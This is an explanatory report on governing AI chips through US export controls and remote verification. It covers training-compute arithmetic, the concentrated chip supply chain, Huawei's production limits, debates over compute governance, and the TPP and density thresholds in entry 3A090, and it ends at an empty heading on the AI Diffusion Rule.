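# Export controls and remote verification as a shared system for governing AI chips

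## AI chips, export controls and verification in outline

Export controls on AI chips are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or customers. The United States has applied them broadly to China since October 2022, and it and several allies also restrict exports of the machines and components used to make such chips. Remote verification means checking where a chip is, who controls it or what it is computing without an inspector on site. A government could use such checks to enforce its own export rules. Researchers have also proposed them as a basis for agreements among several countries, including rivals, to limit dangerous AI development.

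### Chips and the arithmetic of training

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that performs a huge number of multiplications and additions at once. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers. Training the model means repeatedly adjusting those numbers using large amounts of text or other data, and running it means using them to produce an answer. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an ordinary processor does far too slowly. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and the H100's successors in Nvidia's Blackwell family do the same job.

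The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Legal limits on training a model are usually set as a total number of FLOP, while limits on chips are set in FLOP per second, which measures speed.

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose that each one manages 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^14. Then:

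10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A single H100 would need about 7,900 years to finish. About 29,000 of them would finish in 100 days, and 10,000 in 290 days. An H100 cost $34,000 on release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. At that price, the chips needed to finish in 100 days would cost roughly $1 billion, not counting buildings or electricity.

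Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times as much as the example. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much as the example. 2,900 H100s could reach that threshold in the same 100 days.

Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. A quoted speed therefore means little without the bit length. The US export rules score chips by total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by bit length.

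AI developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve its users. A shortage of chips limits both the models a country can train and how many copies of them it can run.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. The designer then sends the finished files to a factory, nearly always one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on discs of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across.

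TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI judges that this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package. Packaging gets less attention than lithography, but its supply is just as concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how to enforce international AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield.

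Because there are so few suppliers, a small group of governments can regulate almost all new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a tracking scheme could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, and that in the worst case governments could halt production.

Huawei is the main exception. After US controls restricted its access to TSMC, it built its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, so a tracking scheme that starts at TSMC would miss all of them. Ascend chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025, but their share of computing power is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power of Huawei's expected output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

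The chip supply chain is concentrated only up to manufacturing. Chip companies often deliver to server makers, which then sell to other firms, so a chip designer's sales records may show the first buyer and not the company that eventually uses the chip.

### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Since chips differ widely in power, Epoch AI also converts the totals into H100-equivalents. The method, described in its *AI Chip Owners*, is to divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, which real performance does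 not always match. The underlying sales figures are also uncertain, and most of their ranges span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credited Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. That puts the total near 20 million, which happens to match the number of physical chips and makes the two easy to confuse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%. A good part of the rest has no clear owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from the same institute's data, are left with 3.36 million out of 20.2 million in the hands of smaller companies and unknown owners. (They write "chips", though the total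 fits H100-equivalents better.)

Countries' shares of AI computing power depend on whether chips are counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the institute's findings, estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 5% for Chinese owners leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and adding the median would raise the Chinese-owned share to nearly 9%. The two measures would still count different things, because a Chinese company can own or rent chips in a third country.

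At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both owned very little of that hardware and rented it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. These two and the other leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's stock.

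The year-end figures quickly went out of date because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about a tenth of the total AI chip computing power that existed nine months earlier.

### How an export control works

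Whether an export needs permission depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates exports of AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, with performance thresholds that determine which products are restricted. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS also sets extra licence requirements for buyers on its Entity List, a register of organisations that it considers a risk. Certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, can also trigger a licence requirement for goods that would otherwise need none.

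When a transaction needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve or approve with conditions. Those conditions are one way to introduce verification, since BIS could require the exporter to check on its chips after the sale.

US export controls can still apply to an item after it has left the United States. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new party inside the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Both can require a US licence.

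Many of TSMC's customers could still arrange their business so that their chips never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC depends on American tools, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence even when its designer, manufacturer and buyer are all foreign.

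Suppose a distributor in Malaysia lawfully buys servers containing H100s and then sells them to a company in China. The sale is a re-export and needs a licence from BIS, even though neither party is American. But if the distributor doesn't apply for one, nothing in the licensing system alerts the agency.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical mechanisms from a computer scientist's point of view, Ansari (2026) argues that chip export controls as a whole assume someone can confirm who is using a chip and for what after it is sold, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent chips through the cloud or combining many weaker ones. The controls provide no way to do any of this. Cloud rental is especially awkward for export law because the customer gets the computing power without importing anything.

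### Where a chip is, who controls it and what it computes

Verification is meant to fill that gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS guide for policymakers, divides it into checks on a chip's location, its user and its use.

Where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for can vary independently. A server may stay at its licensed location while its owner rents it to a company on the Entity List. A location check could catch the violation if the server were moved, but it wouldn't detect the rental. A legitimate company in a permitted country can also use its own chips for a forbidden purpose. Because so much of the world's computing power is for hire, knowing where a chip is and who owns it often gives little indication of who is using it.

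The methods also differ. To check a chip's location, an inspector can visit or an auditor can direct a video walkthrough, though a determined cheat might stage the walkthrough or fake it with AI. A server at a known place can also time the chip's signed reply, since a distant chip cannot reply as fast as a near one. To check users, an exporter can search corporate records for hidden owners before the sale. Avellar notes that this screens buyers but cannot provide continuing surveillance.

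The method for checking how chips are used that Avellar considers ready within about a year is to compare the customer's declared purpose with its known line of business. This can expose, for example, a furniture wholesaler ordering a thousand servers, but it cannot show what the servers compute. Measuring that on the chip itself is much further off. Ansari lists on-chip counting of operations among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years before enough chips carry it.

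### National enforcement and international agreements

When the United States enforces its own export controls, it sets the limits, decides who does the checking and judges the evidence. BIS, exporters or independent auditors could do the checking, though BIS would first have to set up a scheme to accredit the auditors. The likely violators are smugglers, front companies and careless distributors. A check can be useful against them even if it can be beaten. Avellar's standard is that it should make evasion more expensive, and a suspicious result can lead to an investigation.

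An agreement among several countries needs evidence that all of them accept, and China may not accept an American agency's finding about American chips. Each side would also have to open its own data centres to checks of some kind, whereas export enforcement looks only at chips that have gone abroad. The potential cheat would be a state with its own laboratories and intelligence services, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Avellar nonetheless sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. It could plausibly test tools such as a timing check or a signed reply from a chip, but it is less clear how a system under one government's control would lead its rivals to trust the results.

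An agreement that forbids training above a certain size also needs wider coverage than export controls do. BIS can make useful progress by catching some diverted shipments, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors under such an agreement must watch the chips they know about, bring new ones under supervision as they leave the factory, and find whatever a party has failed to declare. In the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, about one in every 700 of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to be able to find an undeclared stock of about that size.

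## Whether controlling chips is a way to govern AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the original case for compute governance, which means governing AI through the hardware it runs on. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and they disagreed about which policies, if any, would be desirable. In outline, their argument runs:

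1. Building the most capable AI systems takes very large amounts of compute.
2. Authorities can detect large stocks of compute, keep people from using them and measure them. They cannot do this nearly as well with data, algorithms or finished models.
3. A few companies in a few countries control the supply of chips.
4. Whoever controls that supply can therefore attach conditions to AI development, and several states could do so together.

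The case for governing AI through chips depends largely on how compute differs from the other things that go into a model. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Chips are easy to count, and each has a rated speed. Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, and only one company can use it at a time. But anyone can copy an algorithm for free once it is published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

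Sastry and colleagues rated each ingredient, and the finished model, on four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements. The "medium" for excluding people from a finished model now looks too high, because developers can exclude people only while they keep the model's file private, and Chinese developers often publish theirs.

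### Getting the same capability from less compute

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Ansari treats this as the most widely discussed threat to compute governance, and quotes Sastry and colleagues conceding that AI becomes "somewhat less governable" each year. Some of the gains come from ideas that need no extra hardware. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, using about the same amount of data and compute they already had.

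Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 29,000 H100s and 100 days to train today would take about 9,700 next year and 1,100 in three years to train in the same time. By then, a legal threshold fixed in FLOP would no longer cover it.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability for far less compute. Ansari describes how a company could use this to escape regulation by training a "teacher" above the legal threshold, never releasing it, and selling a distilled model that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model through further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so regulators looking for large training runs would not notice it.

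The leading developers still need enormous amounts of compute. A distilled model learns from a teacher model that somebody had to train on a large cluster. Companies with many chips can also use efficient methods, so a discovery that helps a poorly equipped laboratory helps its better-equipped rivals too.

The same shortage of chips delays a laboratory less when AI progress is faster. Ansari cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, or a factor of four a year. If a laboratory has a tenth of the leader's compute, grows at the same rate and uses the same methods, it reaches the leader's present level after log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or 20 months. If the assumed gains in efficiency also triple what each operation achieves every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the delay falls to log 10 ÷ log 12 = 0.93 years, or 11 months.

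Controlling chips can delay a rival but cannot permanently deny it a capability. The delay matters less for systems that need little compute. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their proposal, and say that other kinds of regulation would have to deal with them.

### Scattered sites and small computers

A cluster of 29,000 chips is much easier to find than 29 clusters of 1,000. Until recently there was little reason to split a training run across sites, because the chips had to exchange results constantly and links between buildings are slow. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and share its results occasionally. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 this way synchronised once every 38 minutes. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across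 several continents. Mueller, the harshest critic Ansari cites, says AI compute is "just distributed computing", which no government could realistically control.

Ten billion parameters is small by current standards. Kimi-K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). That is 280 times as many, though parameter counts are only a rough guide to training compute. Ansari's sources say it is unclear how well scattered training can keep up with the frontier. Scattering also hides the cluster but not the chip purchases, because each site still needs data-centre chips from the same few factories. Controls on sales therefore keep working after surveillance of large buildings has stopped being useful.

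Rented compute is harder to control, because a customer can spread a job over many accounts and never buy a chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports discussions in a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Several members thought that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to scrutinize more lawful users, including academics and small firms. Other members replied that frontier training is orders of magnitude larger than ordinary research, so a well-chosen threshold could still spare most users from scrutiny.

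Sastry and colleagues do not expect the chips in consumer devices such as phones to train or run the most powerful models, which need many processors with very fast connections between them. They would exempt small-scale computing altogether, partly to protect privacy. This seems right for frontier training, but it leaves a gap. Ansari cites work showing that models far below current thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business.

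The growing use of compute to run models is a more serious problem. A developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and thresholds for training compute don't count this extra compute. A single copy can also run on too few chips for anyone to find. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators could never reliably find every copy, and conclude that governments must regulate development as well as use. But once someone has published or stolen a model, it is too late to regulate its development, and controlling chips can limit only how many copies people run. That limit matters for an army or a national economy but hardly at all for a small criminal group.

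### China's own chips

Epoch AI, which has published the most detailed recent estimates of Chinese production, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 chips in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

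The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion, even though it assumes Huawei makes more chips. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would still be only about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei making more AI chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, now has plenty of capacity for the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and estimates that making millions of Ascend processors a month would take no more than 20,000 wafers. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out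 in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for one stage of running models, not for training.

Huawei's output could drop to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it had to depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, compete for the same supply. Epoch AI assumes that by 2028 they will take 35% of the output of CXMT, the largest Chinese producer. If they use the memory as efficiently as Huawei, all Chinese designers together would reach about 1.5% of Nvidia's output.

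Smuggled memory would help Huawei, but not enough to match Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that obtaining ten times its domestic supply in 2028 would cost Huawei more than $40 billion, and it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

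Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast the chip can run a model. Epoch AI projects that, measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory will rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Measured by computing power, it will rise from about 0.5% to 1%. China may therefore find it easier to catch up in running AI than in training it.

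Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 processors, compared with the 72 that Nvidia links in a rack. But signals between distant processors in the Huawei system have to pass through shared links that can become congested. Software is another weakness. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) cites analysts who say that Chinese developers still often rely on American chips for training.

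In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) adds that the company admitted it could not meet demand. An earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory.

Whether this supports compute governance depends on what the controls are for. Nvidia's 25-fold advantage matters most if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, but China's absolute output matters more if the aim is to stop anyone from training above a fixed size. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would on paper be enough for 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 100 days. Weak software and the large share of chips built for running models rather than training them would reduce that number considerably, but perhaps not to zero. Foreign suppliers therefore probably cannot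 prevent Chinese training runs of that size without China's cooperation.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones throughout the period of broad US controls. Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single score, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed models from January 2026. According to scaling01, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 came third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind American models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

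Researchers at Stanford University go further, saying that the gap between the US and China "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). China could still be several months behind, because a small difference in score can take months to make up, and scores bunch together on tests that all the leading models do well on.

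RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have slowed China substantially, contrary to the obvious conclusion that they have failed. It argues that the controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any one training run. A country with too few chips can still gather enough for one very good model, but it then has fewer left for experiments, other laboratories and customers.

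The ownership figures fit this account. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using, even including Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they could use more computing power than they owned, but they divided it among many developers.

It is much harder to say how many months of the lag come from export controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the controls did, so it has no baseline from before them. A lack of money could also explain part of the lag. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as to American restrictions. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

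The Chinese government also keeps some chips out, so at least part of the shortage in 2026 was its own choice. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy would let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to produce. But the government reportedly approved imports selectively, and in some cases required buyers to order Chinese chips as well.

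Chinese developers seem to perform better than their hardware alone would explain. Under the growth rates assumed earlier, a lag of seven months corresponds to roughly a fourfold shortage of compute, but the hardware gap between the leading American developers and a typical Chinese one is probably larger than that. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts do not think this is the only explanation and also point to efficiency.

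The evidence is good that China has much less compute than it would like, and decent that American controls are one cause. It does not show that the controls account for most of the seven-month lag, or that the lag would have disappeared without them.

### From controlling supply to setting conditions

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, disputes the idea that controlling chips gives lasting control of AI. It gives three reasons: rising demand has made smuggling through third countries lucrative, developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and the AI race is now about spreading AI through the economy as well as building the best model first. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

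The argument about spreading AI is weaker than it looks. Small models reduce the need for the best chips, but a country that wants AI in every office still needs a very large number of processors to run it. Chatham House cites DeepSeek's success as evidence. That success shows that a developer can build a strong model with limited hardware, but we can infer little from it about how many people that hardware can serve.

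A control can still be useful when some people get around it. If smugglers move some chips at a high price, the rival gets fewer chips than it wanted and pays more for them. This argument works for export controls, which aim to slow a competitor down. It is much weaker for a ban on dangerous training, because a single successful evasion could defeat the ban's purpose.

Chatham House would keep controls on compute as part of a layered system that combines thresholds on training compute, limits on who can query a model and how much, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Anyone trying to evade the system would have to get past every layer. At least two of those layers still rely on knowing who has access to large amounts of computing power, and Sastry and colleagues had already said that compute was only part of AI governance. The disagreement is therefore narrower than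 the title suggests, and is about how much AI governance can rely on controlling chips and for how long.

Conditions on chip sales also work only if the buyer still wants the chips. Tang and Tran point out that each new monitoring requirement gives China another reason to build its own, which shortens how long American suppliers have any influence. The Brussels think tank Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) finds that US controls have helped create a captive market for Huawei. The company expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

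Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues that has the same tension. Very strict controls speed up the rival's own industry and very loose ones allow constant evasion, so the most effective policy lies somewhere between. A government cannot use the model to work out whether its current controls are too strict or too loose, but it can use it to understand why tightening them is not always an improvement. A government that withholds chips to keep a rival from developing AI also reduces the rival's dependence on those chips, and it would need that dependence to bargain over how the rival develops AI.

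Several governments acting together would have more influence than the United States alone, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply things that chipmakers need. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. Chatham House agrees that controls need shared rules, but notes that the United States has often changed its own. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule restricted chip sales widely. President Trump scrapped it in May 2025 and later relaxed the limits on some advanced chips, while members of Congress tried to tighten them. Allies have little reason to base their industrial policy on US rules that may not last.

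### Is the window closing?

Ansari argues that hardware-based governance is possible only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, and that this period is ending. Ansari cites times for developing and spreading on-chip counting of operations that total between five and a half and eight years, so work begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would be complete between late 2031 and 2034. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so on-chip counting could arrive at about the same time as those machines.

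The growth of Chinese chipmaking takes away America's ability to impose terms on China, but it need not prevent the two countries from verifying terms they have both accepted. Chinese production is also concentrated. SMIC makes most of the advanced processors and CXMT most of the high-bandwidth memory, although Huawei is building factories of its own. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would have to watch a second set of factories, which would be more work but not obviously impossible.

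One way to test the claim is to track China's share of the world's new computing power. If that share is no higher in 2030 than it is now, the supply side of the argument will have been wrong or at least premature. The result will depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from nearly 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028 if Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory are projected to roughly double as a share of Nvidia's computing power over the same two years.

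Ansari warns that training scattered across many sites could make frontier runs undetectable within a decade. That would require the largest scattered runs to grow faster than the largest runs in single data centres. If scattered runs remain hundreds of times smaller, large clusters will still be worth looking for.

The most informative comparison may be between the gap in chips and the gap in models. Epoch AI expects the speed of Nvidia's best chip to rise from about 7 times that of Huawei's to 17.5 times by 2027. If compute matters as much as the argument requires, and China cannot fill the shortfall with foreign chips, its models should fall further behind. If the lag stays between four and seven months, chips matter less than Sastry and colleagues supposed. In November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could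 reach nine months. But American companies and officials were also cracking down on distillation, which would slow Chinese developers too, so a longer lag would not by itself show that the chip controls were responsible.

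## What United States export rules restrict

BIS has revised its AI chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, but they still start from a score for each chip's processing power. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on that score, the destination and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Since 19 November 2026, it can also depend on who will use the chip over a network.

The term "artificial intelligence" rarely appears in the newest US documents. Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "super intelligence", or "SI", instead. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. In AI safety, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but it does not have that meaning in the export rules.

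### How the rules score a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step is two operations, so TPP is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip works at several precisions, its highest TPP counts. The rules ignore the doubled speed that chipmakers often advertise for data in which the chip can skip many of the zeros.

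An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs at half the speed.

The second score is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only silicon made with modern manufacturing processes, roughly 16 nanometres and below, counts towards the area.

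In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the original chips but the same processing speed, and which it could sell to China. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test in October 2023 and added a density threshold. Without that threshold, a designer might have divided one large processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below the limit. A small chip made in the same way as a large one has about the same density, so the threshold can still cover it.

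Entry 3A090 on the control list now has these thresholds for processors:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that meets any one row is on the list. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are not listed unless their TPP reaches 4,800, as it does in a few gaming cards. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain a listed processor, which matters because most AI chips are shipped inside servers. It has no thresholds of its own.

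Three Nvidia chips show how this works:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 1,600 | About 22.5 | 3A090.a |

The H100 and B200 exceed the TPP limit of 4,800 several times over, so their density makes no difference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and it falls just below the thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It would fall under 3A090.b if its TPP rose to 2,400 or its density to 3.2.

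TPP does not measure memory. The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but the H20 reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. This makes it much better at running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

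### Which chips may go to China

A chip below all these thresholds generally needs no licence for China on performance grounds, but one may still be required if the user is military, the buyer is on the Entity List, or the government singles out the product, as it did the H20. For listed chips, BIS usually applies a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse the application unless the exporter gives it a strong reason not to.

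Since January 2026, chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200 have been exempt from the presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies. It has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

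To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the product is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave, though it may test a sample from each batch
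- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list any remote users based in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or with parent companies there. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales.

The exception covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for the same chip shipped to China directly from Taiwan or Malaysia. The exception is also useless for a chip designed only for the Chinese market, because the cap is half of the chip's American sales and such a chip has none.

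Sales have been far smaller than the rule allows. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Tang and Tran had cited an estimate that nearly a million could go there. China's reluctance to approve imports probably explains much of the difference, so the number sold is a poor measure of how strict the American terms are.

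Oddly, under the January rule, BIS might let a Chinese company buy H200s for a data centre in China, but would presume denial if the company's Malaysian subsidiary wanted to buy them. The company needed no permission to rent the same chips from an independent Malaysian firm.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

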